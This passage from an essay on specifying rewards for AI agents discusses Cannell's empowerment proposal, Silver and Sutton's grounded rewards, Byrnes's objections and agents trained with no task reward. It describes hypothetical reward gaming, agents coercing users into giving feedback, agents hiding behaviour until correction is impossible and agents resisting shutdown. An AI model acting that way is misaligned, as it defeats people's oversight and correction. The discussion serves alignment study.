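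Cannell replies alongside Byrnes's text that the date matters, because if an agent maximised people's empowerment in 2048, how they used it in 2049 wouldn't affect its objective. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the particular problem. Cannell would extend the idea to a continuous schedule, with a learned model of human preferences to cover the short term.

Byrnes still worries about what the agent would do to people before handing over power. It might replace their feelings of trust and friendship with automatically enforced contracts, because the contracts might coordinate people better. Cannell replies that the agent should use a conservative definition of humanity that rules out changing people too much. But he accepts that an agent maximising human empowerment might plausibly want people to upload their minds to computers and reduce the biological population. Many people would regard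 whether to do that as a question of values rather than a technical detail.

By this point, Cannell's proposal includes a discount schedule, a model of short-term preferences and a definition of who counts as human. People must therefore still specify a good deal, which is consistent with the "almost" in his title. His approach may still reduce the work, since what someone wants this week is probably easier to predict than what they will want in a thousand years.

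### Rewards from the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose keeping the reward but changing its source. They argue that when experts score an agent's actions before seeing the results, the agent can't discover strategies the experts fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which are signals of what happened, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. A person can also provide a grounded reward, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good instead of judging the recipe.

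In their two-level sketch of a general-purpose agent, a user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network selects and combines signals, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps, into a reward that trains the agent. The user also reports their satisfaction, and this feedback adjusts the network. This resembles the experiment with boxes of food, in which one function judged the agents and another guided their learning.

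Silver and Sutton think this would often allow people to correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were maximising paperclips, for example, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before production consumed the Earth's resources. They also expect the time needed for physical experiments to slow AI self-improvement. They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents worked alone for long periods, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

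Byrnes objects that adjusting the reward helps only if some setting of it is safe. If the fitness agent's reward depends on steps and hours of sleep, the agent could recommend attaching the step counter to a dog. If the user complains and the network shifts all the weight to sleep, the agent could recommend lying still so that the tracker records wakefulness as sleep. Byrnes thinks that with a sufficiently capable agent, every combination of such signals would lead to dangerous behaviour, so choosing cleverly between them wouldn't solve the problem.

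An agent could also game the user's feedback. Byrnes imagines a button that a person presses whenever the agent does what they mean. A capable agent might force the person to press it. He describes this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. He argues that adding a layer of feedback only shifts the problem. Trial and error would also stop working if an agent foresaw that people would correct it and hid its behaviour until they could no longer do so.

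Neither side has tested its claim on the kind of agent in dispute. Byrnes argues from imagined cases, and he thinks a safe reward probably exists although nobody has found it. Silver and Sutton describe their design in a few paragraphs and give no reward function to examine. The experiments with practitioners show that trial and error often leaves people with a faulty reward, even for a small game and an agent that can't resist correction. This is a reason to doubt that user feedback alone would be enough.

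### Agents with no task reward

Byrnes directs much of his criticism at what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour or the state of the world. Curiosity depends on what the agent predicts, so it isn't a behaviourist reward. But Byrnes says that a curiosity drive makes safety problems worse, because an agent that values satisfying its curiosity has a goal that its designers didn't ultimately want.

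The scope of Byrnes's objection depends on whether the deployed agent still pursues the intrinsic reward. An agent that pursues it while working for people may resist anything that reduces its learning or control, including being switched off. If designers use a curious agent only to collect data in a simulator, and then train a separate agent on that data, the first agent's objective doesn't control the deployed system. The second agent still needs a goal, and Byrnes's objection applies to whatever reward supplies it.

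Byrnes's argument about coercing people for reward doesn't apply directly to a model trained only to predict, because the model has no reward to seek. Someone must still define the best action, so the problem of specifying the target remains. Byrnes thinks language models often follow instructions in a common-sense way because they learned mainly by imitating human text, and he warns against expecting the same of agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. On his account, a language model's good behaviour when it has no task is little evidence of how a robot trained only on curiosity would behave.

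### What people still supply

The table shows what people contributed in the main families of experiments, with typical examples.

| Contribution | Curiosity and skill discovery | Zero-shot learning | Training on self-confidence | Language agents without a task | Empowering assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Games, simulated robots | Simulated bodies, mazes | Questions and prompts | An island with blocks | Grids, games, code |
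| Observations | Image features, classifier inputs | State features | Text | Descriptions of objects | The person's state and actions |
| Data | The agent's own experience | Recorded movements | Human text, problem sets | Human text, a persona file | Simulated people, finished code |
| Resets | A return to the start | New episodes | A fresh prompt | Every hour | New layouts or games |
| Prior over tasks | Equal use of each skill | Random task vectors | Choice of questions | "Curious" persona | Assumptions about people's goals |
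| Later task | None, or a task reward | Rewards for recorded states | The next prompt | One sentence | The person's own actions |
| Test | Game or benchmark score | Benchmark score | Answer key | Towers and objects counted | Game scores, user ratings |
| Stopping point | Training budget | Training budget | Number of updates | 30 hours | Training budget |

Much of this table also applies to ordinary reinforcement learning. Someone who writes a task reward also has to choose an environment, sensors, resets, a test and a stopping point. Removing the reward moves specification into these choices only if they now determine something that the reward would otherwise have determined.

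Even without a task reward, people's choices sometimes clearly shape what an agent learns. Pappalardo's definition of a goal, for example, largely determined which later tasks the agents could learn. In zero-shot learning, the prior over tasks determines which requests an agent will confuse with each other. In self-confidence training, the model's idea of a good answer comes from earlier human text, and when training stops can determine whether the model improves or collapses.

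In skill discovery, zero-shot learning and the island study, people mostly postponed choosing the task. The curious game-playing agents are the clearest case of specification disappearing, because nobody gave them a task afterwards either. How well they did depended on the game, which may be acceptable to a supervisor who has no particular outcome in mind.

Postponing the choice of a reward until after training is easier to defend than moving that choice into a classifier's inputs or the texts a model learns from. A reward revealed after training is still a formula that people can check on simple cases, as Knox and colleagues did with the driving rewards. A supervisor can't check the inputs or texts this way. Choosing them may affect the agent just as much, but nobody wrote those choices down as a statement of what they wanted.
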